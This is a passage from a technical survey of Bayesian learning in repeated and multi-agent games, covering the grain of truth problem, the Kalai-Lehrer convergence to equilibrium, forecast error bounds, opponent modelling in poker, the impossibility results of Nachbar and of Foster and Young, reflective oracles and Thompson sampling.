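Any event with positive true probability therefore has positive probability under the belief. The argument holds for any types. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (2007) studies the same kind of weighted average for predicting sequences, also without assuming that observations are independent or depend only on the latest state.

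### A limit on the total error

The same inequality limits how much forecasting error the planning agent can accumulate. Relative entropy is a convenient measure of error for one round. If the true policy gives action $a$ probability $\theta^*(a \mid h)$ and the planning agent's averaged forecast gives it $\bar\pi(a \mid h)$, the error is

$$d(h) = \sum_a \theta^*(a \mid h)\,\ln\frac{\theta^*(a \mid h)}{\bar\pi(a \mid h)}.$$

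This is zero if the two agree and positive otherwise, and it is measured in nats. If the partner is certain to take an action that was predicted with probability 0.5, the value is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69 nats.

Logarithms turn products into sums, so the expected errors along a history combine into the logarithm of a single ratio: the history's true probability divided by its probability under the belief. Averaging over the true course of play for $n$ rounds,

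$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{n-1} d(h_t)\Big] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\ln\frac{P^*(h_n)}{B(h_n)}\Big] \le \ln\frac{1}{w}.$$

The last step holds because $B(h_n)$ is at least $w P^*(h_n)$. The resulting bound is the same however long play lasts. With ten equally likely types, the expected total is at most $\ln 10$, or about 2.3 nats. With a million, it is at most about 13.8 nats.

The bound is standard in the theory of sequence prediction. *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction* adds that the expected sum of squared prediction errors satisfies the same bound. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* suggests reading the total loosely as a number of mistakes. A standard inequality makes this reading more precise. If the forecast is wrong by at least $\delta$ about the probability of some set of next actions, the round adds at least $2\delta^2$ nats to the total. With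 ten equally likely types, the forecast is therefore off by 0.25 or more in at most 18 rounds in expectation, and by 0.1 or more in at most 115.

These rounds can come late. Imagine ten equally likely types that all cooperate at first. One starts defecting for good in round 100, another in round 200, and so on up to round 1,000, and the partner is the type that waits longest. The planning agent forecasts perfectly until round 100, when it gives cooperation probability 9/10. The partner cooperates, which rules out one type, so in round 200 the forecast is 8/9. The forecast gets worse each time a type could start defecting, and the largest error comes in round 900, when two types are left and the probability given to cooperation is only 1/2. The errors add up to exactly $\ln 10$, the most the bound allows.

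The same arithmetic explains how a firm can build a reputation. *Reputations in Repeated Games* (Mailath and Samuelson, 2013) describes a game in which a firm chooses high or low effort each period and faces a new customer each time. The customer prefers a customised product if high effort is more likely than not, and a standard one otherwise. Customers initially assign a 1% probability to the firm being a committed type, which always makes high effort. Suppose the firm makes high effort in every period. Whenever a customer thinks high effort is at most 50% likely, observing it at least doubles the probability of the committed type. That probability can double at most six times from 1% without exceeding 100%, so at most six customers choose the standard product. This holds even if the firm is an ordinary one imitating the committed type, because customers' beliefs depend only on its actions.

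### From the next action to the whole future

The bound concerns forecasts one round ahead, but a planning agent also cares about later rounds. Kalai and Lehrer's Theorem 1 covers the whole future. If true play is absolutely continuous with respect to the belief, then with probability 1, for every $\varepsilon > 0$ there is a time after which

$$\big|P^*(A \mid h_t) - B(A \mid h_t)\big| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every event } A.$$

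These events include ones that depend on the distant future, such as whether the partner ever defects again. The theorem applies to whatever policy the planning agent follows, even if it plans badly.

The mathematics goes back to a 1962 theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins on the merging of opinions. Suppose two people start with different beliefs about a random process and watch the same data. If the first person's belief is absolutely continuous with respect to the second's, their probabilities for all future events converge, with probability one under the first person's belief. Kalai and Lehrer apply this theorem with the true probability distribution in place of the first person's belief.

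With a grain of truth, one can see why this works by following the true type's posterior probability, $q_t$. Bayes' rule multiplies it after each action by the ratio of the true probability to the forecast:

$$q_{t+1} = q_t\,\frac{\theta^*(a_t \mid h_t)}{\bar\pi(a_t \mid h_t)}.$$

$1/q_t$ never increases on average over what the partner might do. A positive quantity with this property converges with probability 1, so $q_t$ converges to a positive number. Once $q_t$ barely changes, the ratio must be close to 1, so the forecasts nearly match the true probabilities. Blackwell and Dubins apply the same reasoning in their proof to the rest of the game instead of a single round.

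This argument also shows that bad luck seldom drives $q_t$, the planning agent's probability for the true type, far below its starting value. The chance that it ever falls to a hundredth of that value is at most 1%. If $q_t$ starts at 0.1, for instance, there is at least a 99% chance that it never drops below 0.001.

Kalai and Lehrer proved the theorem for repeated games, where the environment never changes. Albrecht and colleagues extended it to games with states by treating state transitions as the actions of an imaginary extra player. This turns a game with states into a repeated game with one more player, so the original proof applies. Their version assumes the product posterior, a fixed type for each agent and a positive prior on every candidate. It fails for partners that switch type, as in the earlier example of the partner that tosses a coin to choose between "always A" and "always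 B".

As stated, their result compares the probabilities of single infinite continuations and applies only to those with positive true probability. If the partner never stops randomising, every infinite continuation has probability zero, so the inequality does not constrain the forecasts. Kalai and Lehrer's version avoids this problem because it compares the probabilities of events rather than of single continuations.

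### When near-term accuracy is enough

Many planners need less than absolute continuity. Sandroni (2000), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Convergence to Nash Equilibrium*, discusses a coin with an unknown bias. A continuous prior over the bias gives probability zero to its exact value, and therefore to the long-run frequency of heads that will occur, so absolute continuity fails. Forecasts of the next toss still become accurate if the prior gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of the true bias.

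The frequency-counting learner from earlier, for example, starts with a uniform prior over the partner's fixed probability of playing left. If the partner always plays left, then after 99 rounds the learner assigns a probability of about 0.99 to another left, 0.5 to 100 more lefts in a row, and zero to left forever. In a coordination game that Sandroni analyses, two players with beliefs of this kind coordinate in every round, although each was certain that this wouldn't happen.

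A planner that discounts the future loses little if its beliefs are accurate only about the near future. At a discount factor of 0.95, everything more than 100 rounds ahead carries about 0.6% of the total weight. Sandroni shows that absolute continuity is necessary for accuracy about the whole future, but not for accuracy about any limited stretch of it. *Compatible Measures and Merging* relaxes the accuracy requirement further, to accuracy about the near future at almost all times.

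Total error separates these cases clearly. The table gives it in nats for a partner who always plays left:

| Planning agent's belief | After 1,000 rounds | After a million rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Ten equally likely types, including the true one | at most 2.3 | at most 2.3 |
| Unknown fixed probability of left, uniform prior | 6.9 | 13.8 |
| Certain that the partner tosses a fair coin | 693 | 693,147 |

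In the second row, the total grows without limit, but so slowly that the average error per round tends to zero. *Entropy bounds on Bayesian learning* (Gossner and Tomala, 2008) gives a general result of this kind, bounding the average distance between forecasts and true probabilities over $n$ rounds by a function of the relative entropy accumulated in those rounds. It then applies the bound to the payoff lost while learning in sequential decisions.

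A QuantEcon simulation shows how much the two standards of accuracy can differ. One observer initially expected a coin to land heads about 11% of the time, and another expected 89%. The true figure was 65%. After 600 tosses, their forecasts for the next toss differed by only about 0.01, but their probabilities for some event about the whole future still differed by 0.23.

### Accurate forecasts can leave the type unknown

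The posterior probability of the true type converges to a positive value, which can be well below 1, as it was for the two types that differ only in how readily they begin permanent retaliation.

By Bayes' rule, the ratio of true to forecast probability for the history so far equals $q_t/w$, so $\ln(q_t/w)$ measures the error so far. The expected error from then on is at most $\ln(1/q_t)$. Suppose the planning agent gives tit-for-tat and grim trigger equal prior probability, the partner plays tit-for-tat, and both players have cooperated for a thousand rounds. Both policies cooperate on this history, so $q_t$ is still 1/2. The agent has made no error yet, and its expected future error is at most $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ nats.

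If the agent then defects once and returns to cooperation, the partner retaliates in the next round under both types. In the round after that, tit-for-tat cooperates and grim trigger keeps defecting, so the agent assigns a probability of one half to the partner's actual move. This adds the remaining 0.69 nats of log loss, and the agent now knows the partner's type. If the agent never defects, it never learns the type, but its predictions are still correct because both types keep cooperating.

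Theorem 1 can hold while the partner's type remains unidentified, because it concerns only what will happen under the planning agent's own policy. If that policy includes a defection in round 1,001, a forecast of the whole future isn't accurate until after the partner responds. The theorem doesn't cover how the partner would have responded to a defection that the policy never makes.

### Actions the agent has never tried

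An event is on the path of play if it can occur under the planning agent's policy, and learning about such events is called on-path learning. Theorem 1 guarantees nothing about events off the path, and wrong beliefs about them can substantially reduce the agent's payoff.

For example, each day an agent either works alone, which earns 2, or asks a partner to help with a joint task. The joint task earns 5 if the partner helps and 0 if it refuses. The agent considers two types of partner, one that always helps when asked and one that never does. It gives the helpful type a probability of 0.05, and its discount factor is 0.9.

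Working alone forever is worth 20. Asking once and then doing whatever turns out best is worth 50 if the partner is helpful and 18 if it isn't, or 19.6 on average. The Bayes-optimal policy is therefore never to ask. If the partner is in fact helpful, all the conditions for accurate forecasts hold, because its policy is on the list with positive probability. The agent correctly forecasts everything that happens, since the partner never has to make a choice. But it earns 20 when it could have earned 50, and because it never asks, its probability that the partner is helpful stays at 0.05 no matter how many days pass.

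The same problem occurs in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where both players act every round, when a cautious agent never tests a partner who would cooperate. In both games, the agent reasons correctly from its prior, but experience never corrects the prior's low estimate of the better partner.

### Why the agent may still not play a best response

To choose a best response, the agent has to know what return its current policy will bring and what the alternatives would bring. Theorem 1 guarantees accurate estimates only for the current policy. If the returns still to come can differ by at most $D$ and the belief is within $\varepsilon$ of the truth about every future event, the agent's estimate of its current policy's return is off by at most $\varepsilon D$. The agent that works alone correctly expects a return of 20, but its estimate of the return from asking, 19.6, is off by more than 30.

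If forecasts were this accurate for every policy the agent could adopt, the agent would lose at most $2\varepsilon D$ by acting on them, because it might overestimate the value of the policy it chooses by up to $\varepsilon D$ and underestimate the value of the best one by the same amount. The agent can reach this accuracy through observation only if it keeps testing the alternatives, or if the types on the list are so different that it can tell them apart in ordinary play.

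Identifying the type would be enough for an exact planner. The earlier bound on the loss against a type with prior probability $P(\theta)$ also holds partway through the game, with the posterior in place of the prior. When the true type's posterior is $q_t$, the rest of the Bayes-optimal policy falls short of the best response from that point by at most $D(1-q_t)/q_t$. This is about 1% of $D$ at $q_t = 0.99$, but 19 times $D$ at $q_t = 0.05$, which is too large to rule out any possible loss. Even at $q_t = 1$, the bound covers only play from the current history onward, so it leaves out whatever the agent lost or provoked while it was still learning.

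### When cards stay hidden

The error bound still holds when the other agents have private information, such as poker cards, if it is applied to the planning agent's own observations instead of the other agents' actions. Each type still implies a probability for every sequence of observations, and the belief still gives a weighted average of these probabilities, including the true type's. Albrecht and colleagues note that Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz extended Kalai and Lehrer's result to interactive POMDPs in 2006. But the planning agent can forecast its observations accurately without knowing the other agents' policies, even if it has tried every action.

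Suppose a buyer privately values each item as high or low, with equal probability, and never reveals which. Under one policy, the buyer accepts the seller's price if the value is high and rejects it if the value is low. Under another, the buyer does the reverse. The seller sees acceptance half the time under both policies, so it can never tell them apart.

Nguyen, Seo and Wang (2026), in *Scalable Opponent Strategy Estimation in Imperfect-Information Games*, call such policies observationally equivalent. Two opponent strategies are equivalent if they give the planning agent's observations the same probabilities whatever strategy the agent uses. The agent loses nothing by failing to distinguish them as long as it sees its own payoff at the end of each play, because equivalent strategies then earn it the same expected payoff and have the same best responses. The seller therefore doesn't need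 to know which kind of buyer it faces. This guarantee wouldn't hold for a care robot whose reward depended on a resident's unspoken comfort, because the robot wouldn't observe its payoff.

Two policies are not equivalent in this sense if the learner could tell them apart only by taking an action it has not yet tried. In the earlier example, asking for help would immediately distinguish the two partners, who have different best responses. The learner has to explore to detect such differences, though it can safely ignore any that no strategy could reveal.

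Ganzfried (2025), in *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games*, calls a method consistent if its model approaches the opponent's true strategy as the number of games grows. He assumes that the opponent draws one strategy from a known prior and plays it in every game. Even under these assumptions, the sampling method that Southey and colleagues used in poker is not consistent, because it compares a limited number of strategies drawn in advance, and the true one is unlikely to be among them.

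The belief doesn't become accurate just because the true strategy is an average of the sampled ones. In Ganzfried's example, the opponent plays rock, paper and scissors with equal probability. The three sampled strategies have probabilities (0.2, 0.4, 0.4), (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.3, 0.5), which average to exactly the true strategy. But Bayes' rule weighs each sample by how likely it is to have produced the whole match on its own, so the belief converges to the first sample alone.

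Ganzfried's alternative, FMAP, searches all possible strategies for the one with the highest posterior probability. He formulates the search so that any local optimum is also the best solution overall. He proves that FMAP is consistent under two conditions:

- Some set of the planning agent's own strategies produces observations that, taken together, fit only one opponent strategy.
- The agent plays each strategy in that set in a positive share of games, and the share doesn't shrink to zero in the long run.

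Even if the opponent gets a turn at every possible decision point, the observations may not reveal which cards led to which action. Ganzfried points out that an agent playing a best response to its current model may also fail to collect the observations it needs.

He tested FMAP on Kuhn poker, a game with three cards and one round of betting. Each method played 3,000 hands against each of 100 opponents, and the sampling methods used ten samples. By the last hand, FMAP's expected profit averaged 0.573 per hand, compared with 0.557 for the best sampling method. A player who knew the opponent's strategy would have earned 0.576, and the most profitable equilibrium strategy would have earned 0.173. All the learning methods played best responses to their current models without deliberately exploring. The result shows that near-optimal profits are possible in a small game without deliberate exploration,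 but it doesn't test the exploration condition.

Nguyen and colleagues drop the requirement that the observations fit only one strategy, and aim for observational equivalence instead. Their exploration condition is that the agent's strategies, averaged over all plays so far, give every sequence of its actions at least some fixed positive probability. A strategy that never rules out a legal action satisfies this condition. If the fitted model also explains the data about as well as the true strategy does, its predictions become correct for every strategy the agent could adopt. The best response to the model then does as well in the long run as the best response to the true opponent.

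One of their methods keeps a list of candidate strategies but assumes that the opponent draws one from it before each play, with unknown probabilities. It estimates those probabilities from the data, which avoids the problem in the rock-paper-scissors example. Nguyen and colleagues compared it with ordinary Bayesian updating over the same list in two sizes of the bargaining game Deal or No Deal and in Leduc poker, a small game with 468 decision points per player. The lists held 48 strategies for poker and 60 for each bargaining game. They scored each method by its loss relative to the best response, on a scale where 0 is no loss and 1 is the loss from assuming that the opponent picks each legal action with equal probability.

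When the opponent followed a single strategy from the list, ordinary updating scored below 0.07 after one play for every hundred of the opponent's decision points, which is only five hands in Leduc poker. When the opponent mixed several listed strategies, ordinary updating's score stayed between 0.07 and 0.15, while the new method's fell below 0.01 once there was one play per decision point. Methods without a list did worse even with a hundred times as much data. If the list is right, the comparison strongly supports using a short list.

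In those tests all methods learned from the same records of a player who acted at random, so exploring did not reduce their winnings. A player that explores for itself does lose winnings. Both exploration conditions require it to explore in a fixed share of games forever, and Nguyen and colleagues' guarantee covers the best response to the fitted model, not the exploring strategy that collected the data. If the player explores in 5% of hands and loses one chip each time, it loses an average of 0.05 chips per hand however good the model becomes. Gradually reducing the share to zero would remove this loss but violate the conditions. In a separate test on Leduc poker, where the player chose a best response after every hand, the new method still fell below 0.01 within 110 hands against opponents that its list could represent, so the conditions are sufficient but not always necessary.

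Both guarantees also assume that the opponent's strategy stays the same from one game to the next. Exploring then has no consequences beyond the current game. An opponent that punishes the planning agent for its moves in earlier games violates this assumption, and exploring against it can lower the agent's payoffs in every later game.

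## When every agent reasons in this way

The results on accurate beliefs take the other agent's policy as given. If the other agent is also a Bayesian planner, its policy is a best response to its own beliefs, so the policy depends on that agent's prior and candidate set. The first agent's candidate set then has to contain best responses to beliefs over the policies in the second agent's set, which has to contain best responses to beliefs over the policies in the first's. Game theorists call the search for a reasonably large set of policies with this property the grain of truth problem.

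Cutting the reasoning off at a fixed depth, as interactive POMDPs do, doesn't solve this problem. An agent that reasons three levels deep considers only partners that reason at most two levels deep, so when two such agents meet, neither is among the types the other considers.

### A best response missing from the list

In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The matcher wins 1 if the coins agree and loses 1 if they differ, and the mismatcher's payoffs are the reverse. In the only equilibrium, both players choose heads or tails with equal probability in every round.

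Nachbar (1996), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, gives both players the same list of three policies: always heads, always tails, and a fair coin toss every round. Each player gives all three positive probability. If the mismatcher opens with heads, the matcher can rule out "always tails", and heads becomes the better choice. If the mismatcher later plays tails, only the coin toss remains, and every action is equally good. One best response for the matcher is therefore to pick an opening move according to the prior and then copy the mismatcher's opening move for the rest of the game. This policy isn't on the list, because none of the three depends on the other player's moves.

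If the mismatcher uses the mirror image of this policy, whoever wins the first round loses all the others. Suppose both open with heads. From then on, the matcher shows heads and the mismatcher shows tails. After the second round, the matcher has seen a head and a tail, so it is certain that its opponent is tossing a coin. It gives tails a probability of one half in every later round, although tails comes up every time.

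The result depends on how the players break ties. A planner such as Harsanyi-Bellman Ad Hoc Coordination chooses at random between equally good actions. The matcher would then start choosing at random, the mismatcher would soon see both actions and do the same, and both players' forecasts would be correct.

But random tie-breaking can lower the payoffs of players who want to coordinate. Suppose both win 1 when the coins agree and lose 1 when they differ. If their opening moves differ, each copies the other's opening, so they differ again in the second round. Each now concludes that the other is tossing a coin, and both toss coins forever. They each average 0 per round when they could earn 1, even though both forecast correctly and their play is an equilibrium.

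A longer list has the same gap. If the list contains every deterministic rule that looks back at most ten rounds, the best response must keep using information from the opening rounds, so it needs a longer memory than any rule on the list.

### What Kalai and Lehrer proved

Kalai and Lehrer's theorem on convergence to equilibrium has five premises:

1. The players repeat the same finite game forever and discount future payoffs.
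2. Each player knows its own payoffs, though not necessarily anyone else's.
3. Everyone observes every action.
4. Each player holds independent beliefs about the other players and plays a best response to them.
5. For every player, true play is absolutely continuous with respect to that player's belief.

The conclusion is that, with probability 1, for every ε > 0 there is a time after which the probabilities of all future events are within ε of what they would be under some ε-equilibrium of the repeated game. An ε-equilibrium is a set of policies from which no player could gain more than ε by changing only their own. The result holds even if the players don't know that the others are rational.

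Once forecasts are accurate, each player is playing a best response to a nearly correct prediction, which is almost the definition of an equilibrium. But players can still be wrong about actions nobody has tried.

For example, suppose two players in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma have a discount factor of 0.9, and each believes that the other always cooperates with probability 0.2 and plays grim trigger with probability 0.8. Both cooperate, because defecting is worthwhile only if the probability that the other always cooperates exceeds 4/9. If neither would in fact punish a defection, their policies are not an equilibrium, since either player could earn 50 by defecting rather than 30 by cooperating. Replacing each player's real response to a defection with the one the other expects, which is permanent punishment with probability 0.8, gives an equilibrium with the same course of play. Both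 players still cooperate in every round, and neither would gain by defecting.

With more than two players, the same repair relies on the third and fourth premises. Everyone sees who deviated, so the others can respond as that player expected. Because beliefs are independent, the others can produce that response with separate policies.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that play settles on a good equilibrium, or even on a single one, since players may rotate among several. *Limits to Rational Learning* (Levy, 2014) also showed that play need never resemble an exact equilibrium, which settled a question Kalai and Lehrer had left open. In its six-player example, four players randomise in widely spaced rounds and hold a slightly wrong belief about a fifth. In the $n$th such round the belief is off by $\delta_n^3$, but this shifts the four players' probabilities by $\delta_n$. If $\delta_n$ shrinks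 like $1/\sqrt{n}$, the belief errors have a finite sum, so the beliefs contain a grain of truth. But the squared shifts have an infinite sum, so someone with the complete record of play could distinguish it from play under any exact equilibrium. Levy notes that the example depends on very special payoffs.

Long but finite games are a more practical exception. Sandroni and Werlang (1995), in *A comment on 'Rational learning lead to nash equilibrium'*, showed that absolute continuity doesn't imply even approximate equilibrium play in these games, where it ensures only that the players can always apply Bayes' rule.

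Suppose two players play 1,000 rounds of matching pennies, each certain that the other is tossing a fair coin. Every record of play has positive probability under both beliefs, so absolute continuity holds. Every action is a best response to a fair coin, so both may show heads in every round, which is far from equilibrium play. In a finite game, the size of the probability that each player's belief gives to the opponent's actual play matters, not just whether it is positive, and here it is only $2^{-1000}$.

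### A list that contains its own best responses

Kalai and Lehrer illustrated their premises with the family mentioned earlier, which consists of grim trigger and versions of it that also start defecting on a set date even if unprovoked.

The best response to any belief over this family is also in the family. After a defection, every member defects forever, so the best response is to do the same. Before any defection, the history is always unbroken cooperation, so the player only has to choose when to start defecting, if ever.

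In a simple case with a discount factor of 0.9, the partner will either start defecting in round 10 or never start unprovoked. Let $x$ be the probability that it never starts. Defecting in round 9, just before the partner might, is worth 5 + 9 = 14 from that round on. Cooperating until the partner defects is worth

$$3 + 0.9\,[\,9(1-x) + 30x\,] = 11.1 + 18.9x.$$

If $x$ is above about 0.15, the best response is plain grim trigger. Below that, it is the member that starts defecting in round 9.

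If both players give every strategy in the family positive probability and each picks a best response from the family, both priors contain a grain of truth. The players then either cooperate forever or cooperate until the earlier of their two dates and defect from then on.

The list works because someone tailored it to this game. It leaves out tit-for-tat, "always cooperate", and grim trigger with the two actions swapped, a rule that defects until someone cooperates and then cooperates forever. That rule is a poor choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but a player who knew nothing about its partner would have no reason to exclude it.

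### Why a cautious prior is not enough

Nachbar asked whether players could reach equilibrium simply by considering a wide enough range of policies, without choosing their lists to fit the game. He called lists "neutral" if they meet five conditions:

- They don't depend on the payoffs.
- The same criteria apply to both players and to all actions, whatever the actions' names.
- They include trivial variants of each policy, such as one that shows tails wherever the original shows heads.
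- Giving a player more actions doesn't shrink its list.
- For every randomising policy on a list, the list also has a deterministic one that takes only actions the first might take.

He then required each player to learn to forecast the course of play, whichever listed policies the players follow. He also required each player to have a best response on its own list.

Nachbar proved that no beliefs can satisfy both demands for both players if the players are impatient enough and neither has a weakly dominant action, meaning one that is at least as good as every other whatever the opponent does. The result holds at any level of patience in some games, including matching pennies, rock-paper-scissors and Battle of the Sexes, a game in which two players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes. The theorem does not cover the Prisoner's Dilemma because defecting is dominant in a single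 round.

The proof is short for matching pennies. For any deterministic policy on the matcher's list, neutrality ensures that the mismatcher's list includes a policy that shows the opposite side in every round. If the matcher can learn to forecast play against that policy, it will eventually foresee losing every round, when it could average 0 by tossing a coin. The deterministic policy is therefore not a best response. A randomising policy is a best response only if every deterministic policy that takes actions it might take is also a best response. The fifth condition puts one of those deterministic policies on the matcher's list, and the first part of the proof shows that it is not a best response, so the randomising policy is not one either.

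Any standard limit on complexity produces a neutral list, whether it allows policies that use a certain amount of memory or all policies that a computer program can carry out. If the player's belief lets it learn to forecast every policy on such a list, its best response is too complex to be on the list. Adding that response and its variants only makes the new best response more complex still. A list of every possible policy would include the best response, but the player couldn't learn to forecast every policy on it. For any forecasting rule, some policy always takes whichever of two actions the rule considers less likely, so the forecast is off by at least one half in every round.

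In the published version (1997), Nachbar concludes that each player will choose a strategy that its opponent was certain would not be played. *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 2003) generalises the result with a different condition on the diversity of beliefs.

The theorem shows that caution alone can't explain why players reach equilibrium. It doesn't show that they will fail to reach it, and Nachbar says only that failure can't be excluded. The theorem also requires accurate forecasts against every listed policy, while an actual player faces only one. Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, argues that it is enough for players to be able to learn optimal play. Under this weaker requirement, Bayesian players can learn an equilibrium in an important class of games, including coordination games.

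The theorem matters to the designer of a single agent only if the other agents are planners too. The agent's list doesn't have to include its own policy, and it can include a fixed opponent such as tit-for-tat whatever the agent does.

### When payoffs are private

Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, proved an impossibility result that doesn't assume Bayesian learning. The result concerns two-player zero-sum games in which every equilibrium gives every action positive probability, as in matching pennies. Before play begins, each payoff is changed by a small random amount drawn from a continuous distribution. Both players know the distribution, but each sees only its own payoffs. The players are perfectly rational, and they may discount the future at any rate and forecast by any rule that uses only the observed actions.

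If the random amounts are small enough, with probability 1 at least one player never learns to predict the other's behavior, and play doesn't come close to equilibrium. Foster and Young use a lenient standard for learning, which allows occasional large errors as long as the average squared error tends to zero.

The argument is simplest for players who care only about the current round. Suppose the matcher earns $1+x$ instead of 1 when both show heads, and let $q$ be the probability it assigns to its opponent showing heads. Its expected payoff is $q(2+x) - 1$ from heads and $1 - 2q$ from tails, so a rational matcher randomises only if $q$ is exactly $2/(4+x)$. After ten rounds there are $4^{10}$ possible histories, so the forecasting rule can produce at most about a million values of $q$. Since $x$ comes from a continuous distribution, the probability that any of these values equals $2/(4+x)$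 is zero.

Therefore, neither player randomises. If both forecasts were nearly right, each player would foresee the other's move, and the one about to lose would switch, so at least one forecast must be badly wrong in every round.

Patient players might randomise for the sake of later rounds, or reward each other by following predictable patterns. Foster and Young show that if both players forecast accurately, they must still randomise for many rounds in a row, which again requires an exact tie.

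By the same argument, random tie-breaking no longer helps the two players with three policies each. With $x = 0.01$, a matcher convinced that it faces a fair coin values heads at 0.005 and tails at 0, so it always shows heads. Once the mismatcher notices this, the matcher loses every round.

No cleverer forecasting rule can avoid this result, but it has limits. Long-run frequencies may still look like an equilibrium. When both players use fictitious play in matching pennies, each side comes up in the equilibrium proportion, although neither player randomises. The main theorem doesn't cover games with predictable equilibria, but a corollary shows that normally distributed changes to the payoffs of any finite game cause failure with positive probability. The proof also needs exact rationality, so the theorem doesn't cover a player that randomises whenever two actions are nearly equal in value,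 even though such a player gives up little payoff.

### Predicting a program that predicts you

If the players are computer programs and each tries to predict the other by running its code, the first will simulate the second simulating the first, and so on, and neither will finish. No predictor that programs could consult would always be right, because a program could look up the prediction of its own action and then do the opposite.

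*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein et al., 2015) avoids this problem by letting the predictor answer at random in certain cases. In computability theory, an oracle is a black box that programs can consult for answers they may be unable to compute. A reflective oracle takes a program, an input, an action and a number $p$, and returns whether the program takes that action with probability above $p$. It must answer yes if the probability is above $p$ and no if it is below, but it may randomise if the probability is exactly $p$. The program can itself consult the same oracle.

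Suppose a program queries the oracle on whether the program's own probability of showing heads is above one half, then shows tails if the answer is yes and heads if it is no. Always returning yes would be wrong because the program would never show heads, and always returning no would be wrong because it would always show heads. But if the oracle returns yes half the time, the program shows heads with probability exactly one half, and in that case the oracle is allowed to answer at random.

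Some programs run forever without outputting an action. The oracle divides the missing probability among the actions in some consistent way, so every program defines a complete policy.

Fallenstein and colleagues use a reflective oracle to find Nash equilibria of any finite one-round game. They also show that, for certain finite sets of questions, one can construct a game whose equilibria give the oracle's answers.

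Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, take as their set every policy that a program can carry out with random bits and access to one reflective oracle. This includes every ordinary computable policy. It also contains best responses to beliefs over the set, which a program can find as follows:

1. Ask the oracle about $p = 1/2$, then 1/4 or 3/4, and so on. Ten questions locate an action's probability to within about a thousandth, without running the other program.
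2. Use these probabilities to estimate the value of each action to any desired accuracy. Discounting limits how far ahead the program has to look.
3. Choose the better action.

The third step is difficult because two actions may have exactly the same value. Calculating their values to any finite accuracy can't establish a tie, so the comparison could go on forever. The planner therefore describes to the oracle a program that shows heads with probability $\tfrac12[1 + V(\text{heads}) - V(\text{tails})]$, with values scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and asks whether this probability is above one half. The answer identifies the better action if there is one. If the actions tie, the oracle may answer at random, and either choice is optimal.

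The programs form an infinite list, so a prior can give each one positive probability. The average of their policies under the prior is also in the set, so a program in the set can compute a best response to it.

### Known games and unknown games

In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024) extend this construction and prove that it meets Kalai and Lehrer's conditions. They say the 2016 paper suggested this result but did not fully state or prove it. If Bayesian players with a prior of this kind repeat a known game with computable payoffs, their play eventually stays close to that of an ε-equilibrium. In matching pennies, very impatient players end up choosing each action with probability close to one half. They never gain by randomising, but when their actions tie, the oracle's answers make their choice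 random.

This doesn't contradict Nachbar, because the set fails his fifth condition. Wyeth and colleagues describe a policy that in round $t$ queries the oracle about the $t$th program on the list and takes the opposite action to the one the answer indicates. Every deterministic policy in the set is on the list, and in its round this contrary policy is certain to act differently. So no deterministic policy in the set takes only actions that the contrary policy might take.

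Foster and Young's theorem is also consistent with the result. The theorem holds "with probability 1" when payoffs are drawn from a continuous distribution, while the positive result covers computable payoffs, which are countable and so have probability zero under such a distribution. Wyeth and colleagues add that the oracle also affects the beliefs through how it handles programs that never finish, so it can make two actions tie exactly. Digital agents do have computable payoffs, but the contrast shows how much the convergence in matching pennies depends on exact ties.

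In an unknown game, players may not know the rules, the payoffs or even that other agents exist. Bayes-optimal players can then remain far from a best response because they consider exploration too risky, just as the earlier agent never asked for help because it thought its partner had only a 5% chance of being helpful.

Wyeth and colleagues therefore use Thompson sampling, a method from 1933 that explores more. The agent draws one possible environment from its current belief, follows the best policy for that environment for a while, and then draws again. How long it follows each policy depends on the discount factor. With a factor of 0.9, the first seven rounds carry just over half of the weight on future payoffs.

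In the example, the agent would draw the helpful partner about one time in 20 and then ask for help every day for a week. If the partner helped, the agent would know the partner's type after the first day. If the partner refused, the agent would lose 2 a day until the week was over.

For any computable game and any ε > 0, the probability that each Thompson sampler is playing within ε of a best response tends to 1. "Best" here means the best available from the current history, so the theorem ignores any damage already done. Suppose a Thompson sampler faces grim trigger but draws "always cooperate" as its model of the opponent. It defects and sets off permanent punishment. It can then satisfy the theorem by defecting forever, earning 1 per round instead of the 3 from mutual cooperation. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) also notes that two Thompson samplers may not end up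 cooperating in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, because constant defection is also an equilibrium. Which equilibrium they reach depends on their priors and on chance.

### What it would take to run this

Wyeth and colleagues show that some reflective oracles, and the players that use them, are limit-computable. A quantity is limit-computable if a program can produce a sequence of guesses that converges to the right value. For example, a program can guess whether another program ever finishes by running it, answering "never" at first, and changing the answer if it stops. The guesses are eventually right, but someone who still sees "never" after a year can't tell whether that answer is final.

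This is weaker than ordinary numerical computation, in which a user can ask for ten correct digits and know when they are ready. A programmer could use the current guesses in place of the oracle's answers, but would not know how long to wait before acting on them. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein call their solution purely theoretical, but suggest that the computable approximations could lead to practical methods.

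Such a large set of policies would also make learning slow. Suppose the prior halves with each extra bit of program length, and the other agent's program is 1,000 bits long. The bound on total forecasting error is then 693 nats. Under that bound, the forecast could be off by 0.25 or more in up to about 5,500 rounds, compared with 18 for ten equally likely types.

All the players must also use the same oracle, an assumption that Wyeth and colleagues find hard to justify. In a coordination game, one oracle might break ties in favour of heads and another in favour of tails, so a shared oracle already settles part of what the players were supposed to learn from each other. Wyeth and colleagues speculate that the assumption might be reasonable for members of a common culture or for parts of a single mind. There is little reason to make it for a robot that has just joined a team of strangers.

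## When the true policy is not in the set

A planning agent with a short list of types will often meet a partner that follows none of them, and Bayes' rule does not detect this. The posterior probabilities always sum to 1, so even if every type predicts badly, the least bad one can end up with nearly all the probability.

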